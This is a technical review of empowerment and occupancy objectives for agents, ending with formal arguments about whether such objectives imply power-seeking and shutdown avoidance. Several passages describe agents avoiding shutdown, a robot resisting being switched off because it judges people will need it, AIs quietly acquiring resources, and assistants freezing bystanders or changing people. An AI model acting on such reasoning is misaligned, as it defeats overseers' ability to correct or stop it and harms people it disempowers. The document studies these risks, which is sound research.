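Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an occupancy-maximising agent in four connected rooms with a little food in each. It wandered through all of them, but went straight to the food when its energy was low. A comparison agent rewarded for eating, with enough random actions added to give it the same lifespan, mostly stayed near one food source. In another environment, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The occupancy-maximising mouse lured the cat around an obstacle, clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.

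The difference from empowerment is clearest with a pole balanced on a cart, where the run ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. An agent maximising three-step empowerment kept the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent varied its pushes as much as it could without ending the run, so the pole swung from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. In an environment this small, a forecaster can calculate the probability of each push in each state, but the objective still rewards unpredictable trajectories.

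Giving weight to the world's randomness changes the behaviour again. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms "noisy", so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. With β above zero, the agent was attracted to this room, much as a curious agent is attracted to static. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in the room, because they couldn't reliably reach food from there.

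In another experiment, an agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0 and nearly all the time with β at 1. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent values the pet only as a source of randomness, and would presumably also open the fence for a ball that bounced at random.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects to the treatment of death. A body that has died and decayed has higher physical entropy, so a pure entropy maximiser should favour death. These agents avoid it because the designers separated the agent's actions from the rest of the world and decided that a dead agent has only one action. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the formula and how the designers represented death.

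### Does the same mathematics mean the same behaviour?

Kiefer nevertheless thinks that empowerment, maximum occupancy and active inference, the theory of action based on Friston's principle, all maximise some entropy under a constraint. For empowerment, this follows from the definition of mutual information as an entropy minus the uncertainty that remains. The agent needs many possible actions or outcomes, but the outcomes have to depend reliably on the actions. Active inference adds the constraint that outcomes should fit the agent's model. In maximum occupancy, according to Kiefer, the constraint is implicit in the division between agent and world.

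Objectives this similar can still produce different behavior. In the maximum occupancy formula, a positive β makes the agent seek noise, while a negative β makes it avoid noise and brings the objective closer to empowerment. Another small change is to measure the entropy of actions relative to a uniform choice, which subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions. A state with nine actions then scores no higher than a state with two, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek states with more options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that this relative form is common in reinforcement learning.

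Objectives that look different can also produce the same behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic world with an infinite discounted time horizon, an active inference agent whose only preference is to avoid death acts like an agent that receives a constant reward for being alive. Both agents kept the pole close to upright, as did the empowerment agent, so an observer can't tell from a balanced pole which of these objectives an agent has.

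To find out what an objective contributes, researchers need to keep everything else the same. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) provides a framework for this by separating three parts of an agent: how it learns what its actions will do, how it scores the expected results, and how it uses the scores to choose an action. They show that free energy, empowerment, predictive information and a drive to gain knowledge can each serve as the scoring part while the other two stay fixed. The paper provides the mathematics for such comparisons but does not report experiments.

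Existing comparisons of objectives often change other parts of the agent at the same time. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* put three agents in a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent had to visit a corner to see whether it had any. The occupancy agent moved between the corners, while the active inference and empowerment agents mostly stayed near one of them. But the corners are eight moves apart and the empowerment agent looked only five moves ahead, so it couldn't take the other corner into account. It also always chose the action with the highest score, whereas the occupancy agent chose at random with calculated probabilities. The rule for choosing actions is separate from the definition of empowerment, although the paper treats always choosing the highest score as part of that definition.

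The comparison with active inference is fairer, because the researchers varied how randomly that agent acted. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long and acted about equally randomly, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. At least in this small world, the objective affected behavior in a way that the amount of randomness doesn't explain.

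## Agents that share a world: dominance, cooperation and lost options

The agents described so far acted alone or alongside cats, butterflies and other things that had no such objective. When two empowerment-driven agents share a world, each one's actions change what the other can control. Calculating one agent's empowerment therefore requires assumptions about what the other might do.

### Other agents as noise

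Shah and colleagues handle this with the interference channel, a model from communication engineering. An example is two pairs of people talking by radio on the same frequency, where each listener wants to hear only their own partner and the other pair's conversation is noise. In the empowerment version, each agent is both sender and listener. It sends signals by acting on the world and receives them through its own later sensor readings, which the other agents' actions also affect.

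As in the single-agent approximation, small pushes δa have proportional effects. The deviation that agent n later senses is

δy_n = C_n F_nn δa_n + Σ C_n F_nm δa_m + noise

where the sum runs over all the other agents m. F_nn contains the effects of agent n's pushes on its own future state, F_nm contains the effects of agent m's pushes on that state, and C_n selects the parts of it that agent n senses. If two agents have one channel each, the empowerment of agent 1 is

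E₁ = ½ log₂(1 + g²P₁ / (N + h²P₂))

Here g is the gain of its own pushes, h is the gain of the other agent's pushes at its sensor, P₁ and P₂ are the agents' power limits, and N is the sensor noise. The table gives the results in bits when g and N are both 1. The last two columns describe a strong agent and a weak agent that share a world.

| Coupling h² | Each of two strong agents (P = 10) | Strong agent (P = 10) | Weak agent (P = 1) |
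|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.58 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.06 |

With a coupling of 0.25, the strong agent loses about a twelfth of its empowerment to its weak neighbour, while the weak agent loses almost two thirds. A strong agent has much less empowerment when its neighbour is also strong than when its neighbour is weak. The agents haven't moved yet and all have the same objective, so these differences come entirely from their strength and the coupling.

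An egoistic agent maximises its own empowerment. Because E₁ rises when h falls, this objective gives the agent a reason to move to states where others have less effect on what it senses, but no reason to reduce their influence over anything else.

When agents have several channels each, the best way for one agent to divide its power depends on how the others divide theirs. Shah and colleagues have each agent in turn find its best division by water-filling while the other agents' divisions stay fixed, and repeat this until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own division. Under certain conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

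This equilibrium is used only to calculate empowerment. To act, each agent follows the gradient of its own empowerment and assumes that the others do nothing in the current step. The agents therefore don't plan against each other, and game theory alone won't predict how they move. An altruistic agent does the same but follows the gradient of another agent's empowerment.

### Two pendulums and a tendon

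Shah and colleagues first tried this on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied how much torque each agent had and counted a pendulum as "up" if it was within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing up and stay there, while the tendon held the weak one back. When their strengths were similar, both could swing up together, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither agent swung up with a torque below about 0.5.

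The objective explains why an agent swings up, since a single pendulum with a weak motor also scores highest when upright. The agents' relative strength determines which one succeeds, and the tendon lets the strong one confine the weak one. A strong agent explicitly instructed to stand upright would probably hold its neighbour back in the same way. Shah and colleagues call the outcome cooperative when both pendulums are upright, but neither agent's score includes the other's success.

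They then kept the left agent egoistic but made the right one altruistic, so that it maximised the left agent's empowerment. The left pendulum now rose over a much larger range of torques than when both agents were egoistic. The right agent's strength had previously confined the left one, but now the more torque the right agent had, the weaker the left one could be and still rise. The bodies and the tendon stayed the same, so the change of objective must have caused the difference.

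### Two flocks

The second experiment used 125 agents moving at constant speed on a flat surface whose opposite edges join. They followed the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking in which each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent adjust its own turning, but it could sense only its own heading.

When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction and their average empowerment fell steadily. The researchers measured alignment with an order parameter, the length of the agents' average heading vector, which is 1 if all agents move the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. It approached 1 in this flock but stayed near 0 when every agent maximised its own empowerment. The maximising agents still moved in an organised way, forming thin strands and then a single band in which two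 streams moved in opposite directions.

The link between empowerment and sensitivity helps to explain this. Suppose all of an agent's neighbours keep heading north. If the agent also heads north, the alignment rule corrects any small turn it makes. If it heads south, the rule amplifies the turn, much as gravity amplifies a push on an upright pendulum. In a common form of the rule, the southbound agent's turn would grow to 2.7 times its original size in the time the northbound agent's turn would take to shrink to 0.37 of its original size. A forecaster could have worked out from this that the agents would resist heading the same way, but not that they would split into two streams or gather in a band.

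It also fits an altruistic version with 100 agents, in which all but one maximised the empowerment of a single "leader". The leader moved against the flock while the others aligned with one another, the arrangement that most amplifies the leader's turns. Shah and colleagues describe the group as giving up its freedom of direction for the leader's.

Agents had little direct effect on each other unless they were close. The average influence between agents less than 1.76 units apart was about 730 times that between agents 1.76 to 3.5 units apart. The band therefore arose from local interactions, and a program for a large flock could ignore most pairs of agents.

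A similar objective had earlier produced almost the opposite behaviour. Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner (2019) simulated agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach within a fixed time. As Shah and colleagues describe it, each agent saw its neighbours through a simple artificial retina and chose among a few actions by listing the views that could follow each one. The agents stayed together, moved in the same direction and avoided collisions, although the objective included none of these behaviours.

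The sensor probably accounts for much of the difference. An agent that has left its group sees nothing no matter what it does, so it has a reason to keep others in view, which it can do by moving parallel to them. An agent that senses only its own heading doesn't benefit in this way from staying near others. But the studies differed in other ways too. Shah and colleagues built an alignment rule into their world, which gave their agents something to resist, and the two studies used different actions and different ways of counting futures. Settling the question would require testing both sensors in the same flock.

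### A companion in a dungeon

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled character to help a player in a simple dungeon game. The player, the companion and their enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion doesn't know the player's goals. It looks two actions ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

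0.5 E(player) + 0.3 E(companion → player) + 0.2 E(companion)

The first and last terms are the two characters' own empowerment. The middle term, called transfer empowerment, is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings. Without it, a companion far from the player would have no reason to come back, because it can't affect the player's empowerment from there.

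In one scenario, the player walks through a narrow corridor. A corridor offers few options, so a companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of its room. The companion follows the player when transfer empowerment has a weight of at least 0.3. It also tends to stay diagonally next to the player, where it is close without blocking the way.

Other scenarios exposed problems that Guckelsberger and colleagues had to fix. In one, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion could shoot first. But the companion intervened only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points left. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can, so its empowerment stays the same until it dies. The researchers therefore assumed that an injured character's actions sometimes fail. A player with a quarter of their health points left would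 succeed a quarter of the time, and a failed action would have the same effect as waiting. The companion then protected the player from injury as well as death.

The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because it assumed that all the player's actions were equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers added a "trust" rule, which makes the companion's predictions exclude player actions that would probably leave it with no empowerment. They consider a rule like this necessary for supportive behaviour.

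When enemies threatened both characters and the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself, let the player take damage and then killed the player's attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead. These sensible-looking choices depend on weights that the researchers found by trial and error. The evidence comes from a few scenarios that they designed to test particular duties, and no human players took part. Someone who knew only that the companion maximises options would have had trouble predicting that it would avoid the player or disregard non-fatal damage.

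### A replacement for the three laws of robotics?

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws: don't harm people or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself, with earlier laws taking priority. A real robot would have to understand what words like "harm" mean, and people themselves disagree about that. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest three quantities that a robot could calculate instead:

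- **Human empowerment**, which the robot protects or increases, corresponds roughly to not harming people.
- **Transfer empowerment from the human to the robot**, the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, takes the place of obedience.
- **Robot empowerment** leads the robot to preserve itself.

They illustrate the first with a simulated laser beam that blocks a person's path but doesn't affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. This gives the robot a reason to block the laser only when the person is close enough to get through. Standing right next to the person lowers their empowerment, since the robot is then in the way.

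The second quantity, transfer empowerment, rewards a robot for staying where a person can influence it and for reacting consistently to the person's actions, no matter which reaction goes with which action. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, so transfer empowerment is high wherever it has a clear view. A person could learn the robot's reactions and use them as signals, but this is far from the robot following a spoken order.

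Salge and Polani also simulated a robot that switches off when a person comes too close. In a ring around the person, transfer empowerment is high because the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it, but the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore avoid the person. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as "a limited resource", since one agent's full control leaves none for the other.

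For this reason, they prefer transfer empowerment from the human to the robot. The dungeon companion used the opposite direction, from the companion to the player, which rewards the companion for being able to affect the player, whether by helping or by getting in the way. Only the separate term for the player's own empowerment favours helping.

How well the robot predicts people also affects its behaviour. Salge and Polani compared two models of the same person's movements. With the more accurate model, the person added less noise to the robot's predictions, and the robot could keep more empowerment near the person, particularly on the side they were walking away from. A robot with a poor model of people would tend to avoid them, even if they were harmless.

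Salge and Polani don't present these quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they discuss several limits. The robot has to recognise people and know what they can sense and do. If the designers leave out one of a person's senses, the robot won't protect the abilities that depend on it. The horizon also matters, because limiting someone's freedom now can preserve more of it later, as environmental laws do. In experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an assistant that maximised another agent's choices opened a door for it. But with a short horizon, the assistant blocked the way into a tunnel with a large reward at the end, because a tunnel offers few choices.

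Combining the three quantities is difficult too. If human empowerment always came first, tiny differences in it would nearly always decide what the robot did, regardless of the other two. Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that must either scratch one person or let all the robots on earth be destroyed. Under strict priority, it would let the robots be destroyed. They conjecture that a long enough horizon would solve the problem, because a robot that maximised human empowerment over many years would preserve itself and other robots to protect people in the future. They did not test this in their simulations. If they are right, a robot that maximised only people's options would still have a reason to resist being switched off whenever it calculated that they would need it later.

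### The bystander

The laser simulation had only one person in it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant has no instruction to help. They measured "effective" empowerment, the mutual information for one given way of choosing actions, instead of the channel capacity. For an assistant with policy π, the bystander's total is

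J(π) = expected sum over t of γᵗ E(s_t)

where E(s_t) is the bystander's empowerment at step t and γ is a discount factor. The assistant disempowers the bystander if J(π) is lower than it would be with a reference assistant in the same world.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference. Let η be how many more of these actions the assistant takes than the reference would, with later ones again counting for less, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander is certain to lose if

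ηδ > ε

For example, if five extra trade-off actions each lose at least 0.2 bits and other gains are at most 0.6 bits, the total falls by at least 0.4 bits. The theorem amounts to little more than the fact that a total falls when losses exceed gains. It identifies what to measure, but only experiments can show which assistants will take such actions.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 five-by-five grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

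| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives isn't statistically significant. An assistant with a body takes up space in a small grid and can get stuck in an awkward place. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

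In the last two rows, the objective made a large difference in the same layouts. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated these movements as noise that made helping harder. They think the empowerment assistant lacked this reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed random movement. If so, the lower rate comes partly from how the program estimates empowerment, and a different estimate might bring the freezing back.

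The percentages don't measure how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The program chose layouts in which boxes could trap the user at the start, so the assistant usually had something to move. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where an agent had to fetch a key before it could enter its goal, the empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 (96 per cent). The objective was the same as in the first column of the table, so the worlds must account for much of the increase.

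Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. It would not have counted if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing.

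Their measurement is also narrower than the definition. The program varied only an agent's first move, had all agents move at random for the next two steps, and measured how much the first move revealed about where the agent ended up. The result therefore depends on where the boxes and agents are, but not on whether the assistant would block the bystander's next move.

In the 106 layouts with keys, Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. This is strong evidence that leaving the bystander out of the objective caused some of the harm. The equal weights were arbitrary, though, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

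### Empowering humanity

A more ambitious proposal would have a very capable AI maximise the future empowerment of humanity. People's values are complicated and change over time, but health, knowledge and resources help with almost any long-term aim. An AI could therefore serve people's long-term values without learning them in detail. Supporters add that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would need almost the same machinery, because both must predict the future and estimate how much control some agent will have in it. In the pendulum experiment, the selfish and altruistic objectives differed only in whose empowerment the agent maximised.

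An AI that wanted to empower people might first acquire knowledge and resources for itself so that it could help more effectively later. A selfish AI would begin the same way. Supporters accept that observers might not be able to tell the two apart for a long time.

The main objection is that people want power mostly to use it. Someone who spends their savings on a house or a long holiday gives up options for something they value more. An AI that maximised people's future options would always have a reason to discourage such spending, and perhaps to change people so that they no longer wanted to spend.

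Supporters reply that the AI could maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, after which its objective wouldn't depend on how they used that empowerment. This avoids the endless postponement, but the AI could still change people before that date. Supporters would therefore also give the AI a model of people's short-term wishes and a definition of humanity that rules out changing people very much. These additions require some of the detailed knowledge of human values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

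Another objection is that things like friendship and beauty often go along with having more options, but a powerful optimiser would look for cases where they don't. If automatic contracts handled cooperation better than trust does, an AI that maximised empowerment might replace trust with contracts and remove people's desire for trust. Supporters expect the model of short-term wishes to prevent this.

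Channel capacity is also a poor measure of useful control. If a machine encrypted everything a person does and used the result to determine the fate of the universe, every action would lead to a different future. The person's capacity would be enormous, but they would have no idea which action leads to a future they would like. Similarly, a person could in principle type the password to someone else's fortune, so a naive calculation would count that fortune as within reach. People may also prefer less power, for instance so that a typing error can't cause a disaster.

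### Counting goals that people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that deals with part of this problem. It starts from a wide range of goals a person might have and asks how likely the person is to achieve each one, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. The person's power in state s is

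W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

where V(s, g) is the probability of achieving goal g and the sum runs over all the possible goals. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal the person actually has.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable control. Suppose ζ is 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit of power. If they can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, they can give each result a probability of at most ½, so their power is log₂(4 × (½)²), or zero. The encrypting machine should also score badly, as long as the robot models the person as unable to work out the code.

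Heitzig and Potham show that W is at least as large as empowerment in a simple one-step world with a perfectly rational person, if every outcome is a possible goal and ζ is 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) discusses the connection between the two kinds of measure.

The robot is designed to assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. It can therefore increase their power by making commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly and promising to respond to certain commands. People who can rely on these commitments can achieve more goals, and the robot doesn't have to guess which goal they have.

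To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham give the robot the reward

U(s) = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η

where X is 2 to the power W for each person. They suggest a ξ of 1 and make η greater than 1. If two people have 2 bits each, X is 4 for both and the sum is ½. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum rises to 1 + 1/16, which lowers the reward. The loss becomes especially large as someone's last options disappear. A robot with this reward would have a reason to free the bystander in the corner, provided its designers had included the bystander among the people who count.

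The robot also maximises the reward only "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. This should reduce the damage if the measure is wrong. Heitzig and Potham's "cautious assessment" is that such an objective might be safer than one that directly specifies what is good.

Their formula makes the designers' choices explicit, but people must still decide which goals to include, how much inequality to accept and how to model human reasoning. The model of reasoning also gives the robot an incentive to put people in situations where they think clearly, and possibly to change how they think, because people who reason better achieve more goals.

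### Could a vulnerable agent come to care?

All these proposals include other people's options in the objective. An agent that maximises only its own options might also protect others if it depended on them. Salge and Polani point out that people could preserve a robot's empowerment by feeding, repairing or healing it. A robot that can break down and can't repair itself would then have a reason to stay near people and keep them able to help.

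The robot would first have to learn that people are useful. An inexperienced robot can't predict people well, so it might avoid them, as it would an unfamiliar room, and never find out that they can repair it. Salge and Polani think a robot that learns about others this way would need an organised period of socialisation, much as young animals do. The robot's horizon would also have to be long enough to include the next repair.

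Even then, the robot would protect people only as long as it needed them. If it learned to repair itself or found another source of spare parts, its objective would no longer give it a reason to help. In the pendulum experiment, the strong egoistic agent didn't need its weaker neighbour and held it down.

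## Whether these objectives imply power-seeking: the formal arguments

A strong pendulum holding down a weak one is a single case, so several researchers have looked for general proofs that agents will seek power. Others have tried to show where those proofs fall short. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "seeks power", which covers three claims of very different strength. The influence claim is that an agent acts to keep or increase its influence over its own future. The survival claim is that it therefore avoids shutdown and gathers resources. The takeover claim is that it therefore takes control away from others on a large scale.

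For empowerment, the influence claim is true by definition, because the agent maximises how much it could affect its later sensor readings. The other two claims need an argument for empowerment, and all three claims need one for homeokinesis and predictive information.

Most existing arguments are about agents with some other goal. They start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for many different final goals. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and a robot that sorts parcels both need to stay switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012 and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means.

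### POWER and most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends only on the state it is in. Let V*(s) be the largest discounted reward that it could collect from state s onwards, given a reward function R and a discount factor γ. Their measure of a state is

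POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is an average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. POWER is roughly how well an agent would do from s if someone drew its goal at random and it then pursued that goal perfectly.

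Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it reaches a junction and chooses room A or room B, where it remains forever. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Suppose the off state, room A and room B have the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, so its brief visit to the junction doesn't count. Switching off is best in only two of the six possible orders. The proof of the theorem uses the fact that whenever switching off is best, exchanging the rewards of the off state and room A makes staying on best. Among the rearrangements of any reward function, those that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber the rest. With a thousand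 rooms and a different reward for each state, only about one arrangement in a thousand would favour shutdown.

This result depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the off state with the junction, and the two are equally likely to have the higher reward.

Moving to a state with more POWER isn't always best, either. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path gives access to three final states and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first path has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But the second path is best for two thirds of reward functions, because the agent usually wants one of the two states it can reach sooner. An agent that maximised its options for their own sake would still take the longer path, so here it would seek more power than most agents with ordinary goals.

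The theorem supports the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but not the claim that they tend to acquire resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and write that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower other agents.

### One robot has one objective

The theorem is about how many reward functions favor each outcome, but a robot acts on only one reward function. If its rewards are 3 for the off state, 2 for room A and 1 for room B, it will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of those rewards would make it stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls facts about such rearrangements "motivationally inert". They would matter if the designers could easily have given the robot one of the other arrangements by accident,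 but he doubts this is true of intelligent agents that can learn values and are trained with reasonable care.

We can't rearrange empowerment scores, because a state's score follows from what the agent can do there. A permanent off state therefore always scores zero. In the example above, the junction has one-step empowerment of 1 bit, so an agent that maximises one-step empowerment will stay on. As with the off cells on the grid, we can calculate this without considering any other goals. An agent that minimises surprise might choose the off state instead, because a sensor reading that never changes again is perfectly predictable.

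In the Gaussian approximation, more motor power always increases empowerment, but each doubling of power adds less than half a bit per channel. An agent that could get a stronger motor or a larger energy supply within its horizon would therefore have a reason to do so. But in a finite world, its empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states its sensors distinguish, and once it reaches that limit it has no use for more resources.

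Predictive information and the time-loop error don't fit the theorem as they stand, because their values depend on the controller and recent sensor readings, not just on the state of the world. The definition of a state could include the controller's settings and those readings, but they vary continuously, and the theorem requires a finite number of states.

The counting argument is more useful when nobody knows an agent's objective. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it from optimal agents to many others whose choices can be redirected by changing their parameters. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some further simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that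 the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that policies trained with common reinforcement learning methods don't, in general, pursue reward itself. If so, a neural network trained with empowerment as its reward might learn to seek out doorways or open floors instead of empowerment, and a forecaster wouldn't know which. The agent in the block world is easier to predict in this respect because its program estimates empowerment before every move.

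### POWER compared with empowerment

POWER and empowerment both score a state by what an agent could do from it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives more sensible results than empowerment. One of their objections is that empowerment requires someone to choose a horizon, and in some worlds the score does not converge as the horizon grows.

This problem can occur in an environment with only three cells. Suppose an agent in a central hub must move into one of two side rooms, and from a side room must move back to the hub. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number of steps it can only be in the hub, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as the number of steps increases, whereas POWER approaches a single value as γ approaches 1.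 For independent, uniformly distributed rewards, that value is 7/12.

The alternation can affect what the agent does. With a horizon of one or three steps, it would choose the hub over being switched off, but with a two-step horizon both score zero, so it has no reason to prefer the hub. The grid agents described earlier didn't have this problem because they could stay put, so they could also reach in n + 1 steps any cell they could reach in n. A random stopping time, like the one Ji and colleagues used, also removes the alternation. If the average stopping time is long, the agent is about equally likely to stop in the hub or in a side room, and its empowerment approaches half a bit.

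Another objection is that empowerment can miss choices made along the way. Suppose an agent goes through one of two doors and then enters one of two rooms. In the first building, each door leads to a different room, while in the second, both doors lead to both rooms. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether it looks one step ahead or two, but it can choose the door and the room independently only in the second. POWER reflects this difference, since it is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second when γ is 1/2 and rewards are uniform.

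Turner and colleagues accept that measuring the agent's influence over whole paths could fix this. Tiomkin and colleagues' generalised empowerment can measure that influence, and gives 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

Another problem with POWER is that it assumes the agent acts perfectly. By this standard, people have the power to win the lottery, since they could choose the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding particular actions among an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can find three of the states, and 5/6 if it can find all five.

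These examples are good reasons to prefer POWER as a definition of power. But to predict what an empowerment-driven agent will do, we still have to use its empowerment scores, however odd, because the agent acts on them.

### Does every ideal agent seek empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents may seek empowerment even if nobody designed them to. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world that could explain its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could do this computation. A more practical version, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour using a mixture of policies, ζ, instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term intended to draw ζ towards the optimal policy, π*.

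Their argument relies on a common method of estimating empowerment. The mutual information between an agent's actions a and their outcome o depends on p(a|o), the probability that the agent took those actions given that this outcome followed. Since p(a|o) is often hard to calculate, a program learns an approximation, q(a|o). *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) derives the resulting error:

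estimated information = true information − average divergence between p(a|o) and q(a|o)

The divergence is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the estimate is exact when the two distributions are equal.

Hayashi and Takahashi replace p(a|o) with π* and q(a|o) with ζ. They argue that the divergence between π* and ζ disappears as Self-AIXI learns, and conclude that learning maximises the agent's empowerment.

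But reducing the divergence only improves the estimate. The robot described earlier chooses left or right and ends up on the wrong side one time in ten. If it chooses each direction half the time, the true information is 0.53 bits. If its program at first assumes that the outcome matches the choice only 60 per cent of the time, the estimate starts at 0.20 bits. It rises to 0.53 as the program learns the correct figure, but the robot gains no control over where it goes. If its motors were disconnected, learning would raise the estimate to zero, which would maximize the bound even though the robot couldn't affect anything.

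To increase the true information, the agent would have to change how it chooses its actions or move to a state where those actions have more effect. Hayashi and Takahashi write that maximising reward often requires seeking such states. If so, the agent is seeking power as a means to reward, which is the familiar explanation they wanted to go beyond.

Replacing p(a|o) with the optimal policy is also a mistake. A policy gives the probability of each action before the outcome, whereas p(a|o) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that outcome o followed. Suppose the robot receives a reward for being on the right, so the optimal policy never chooses left. If the robot has been trying both directions equally often and ends up on the left, the probability that it chose left is 0.9. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) uses separate distributions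 to infer actions from outcomes, to generate the actions for measuring empowerment, and to control the agent.

If we take the replacement literally, the empowerment is zero. Over a single step, π* depends only on what happened before the action, so if π* equals p(a|o), the outcome carries no information about the action. The alternative is to include a record of the agent's actions in the outcome, as Hayashi and Takahashi's definition of a history seems to do. The outcome then always reveals the actions, even if they have no effect on the world.

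The argument about learning has a further gap. The earlier result cited is that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches that of the optimal policy. This doesn't require ζ to approach π*, because two policies can earn the same reward while choosing differently between equally good actions.

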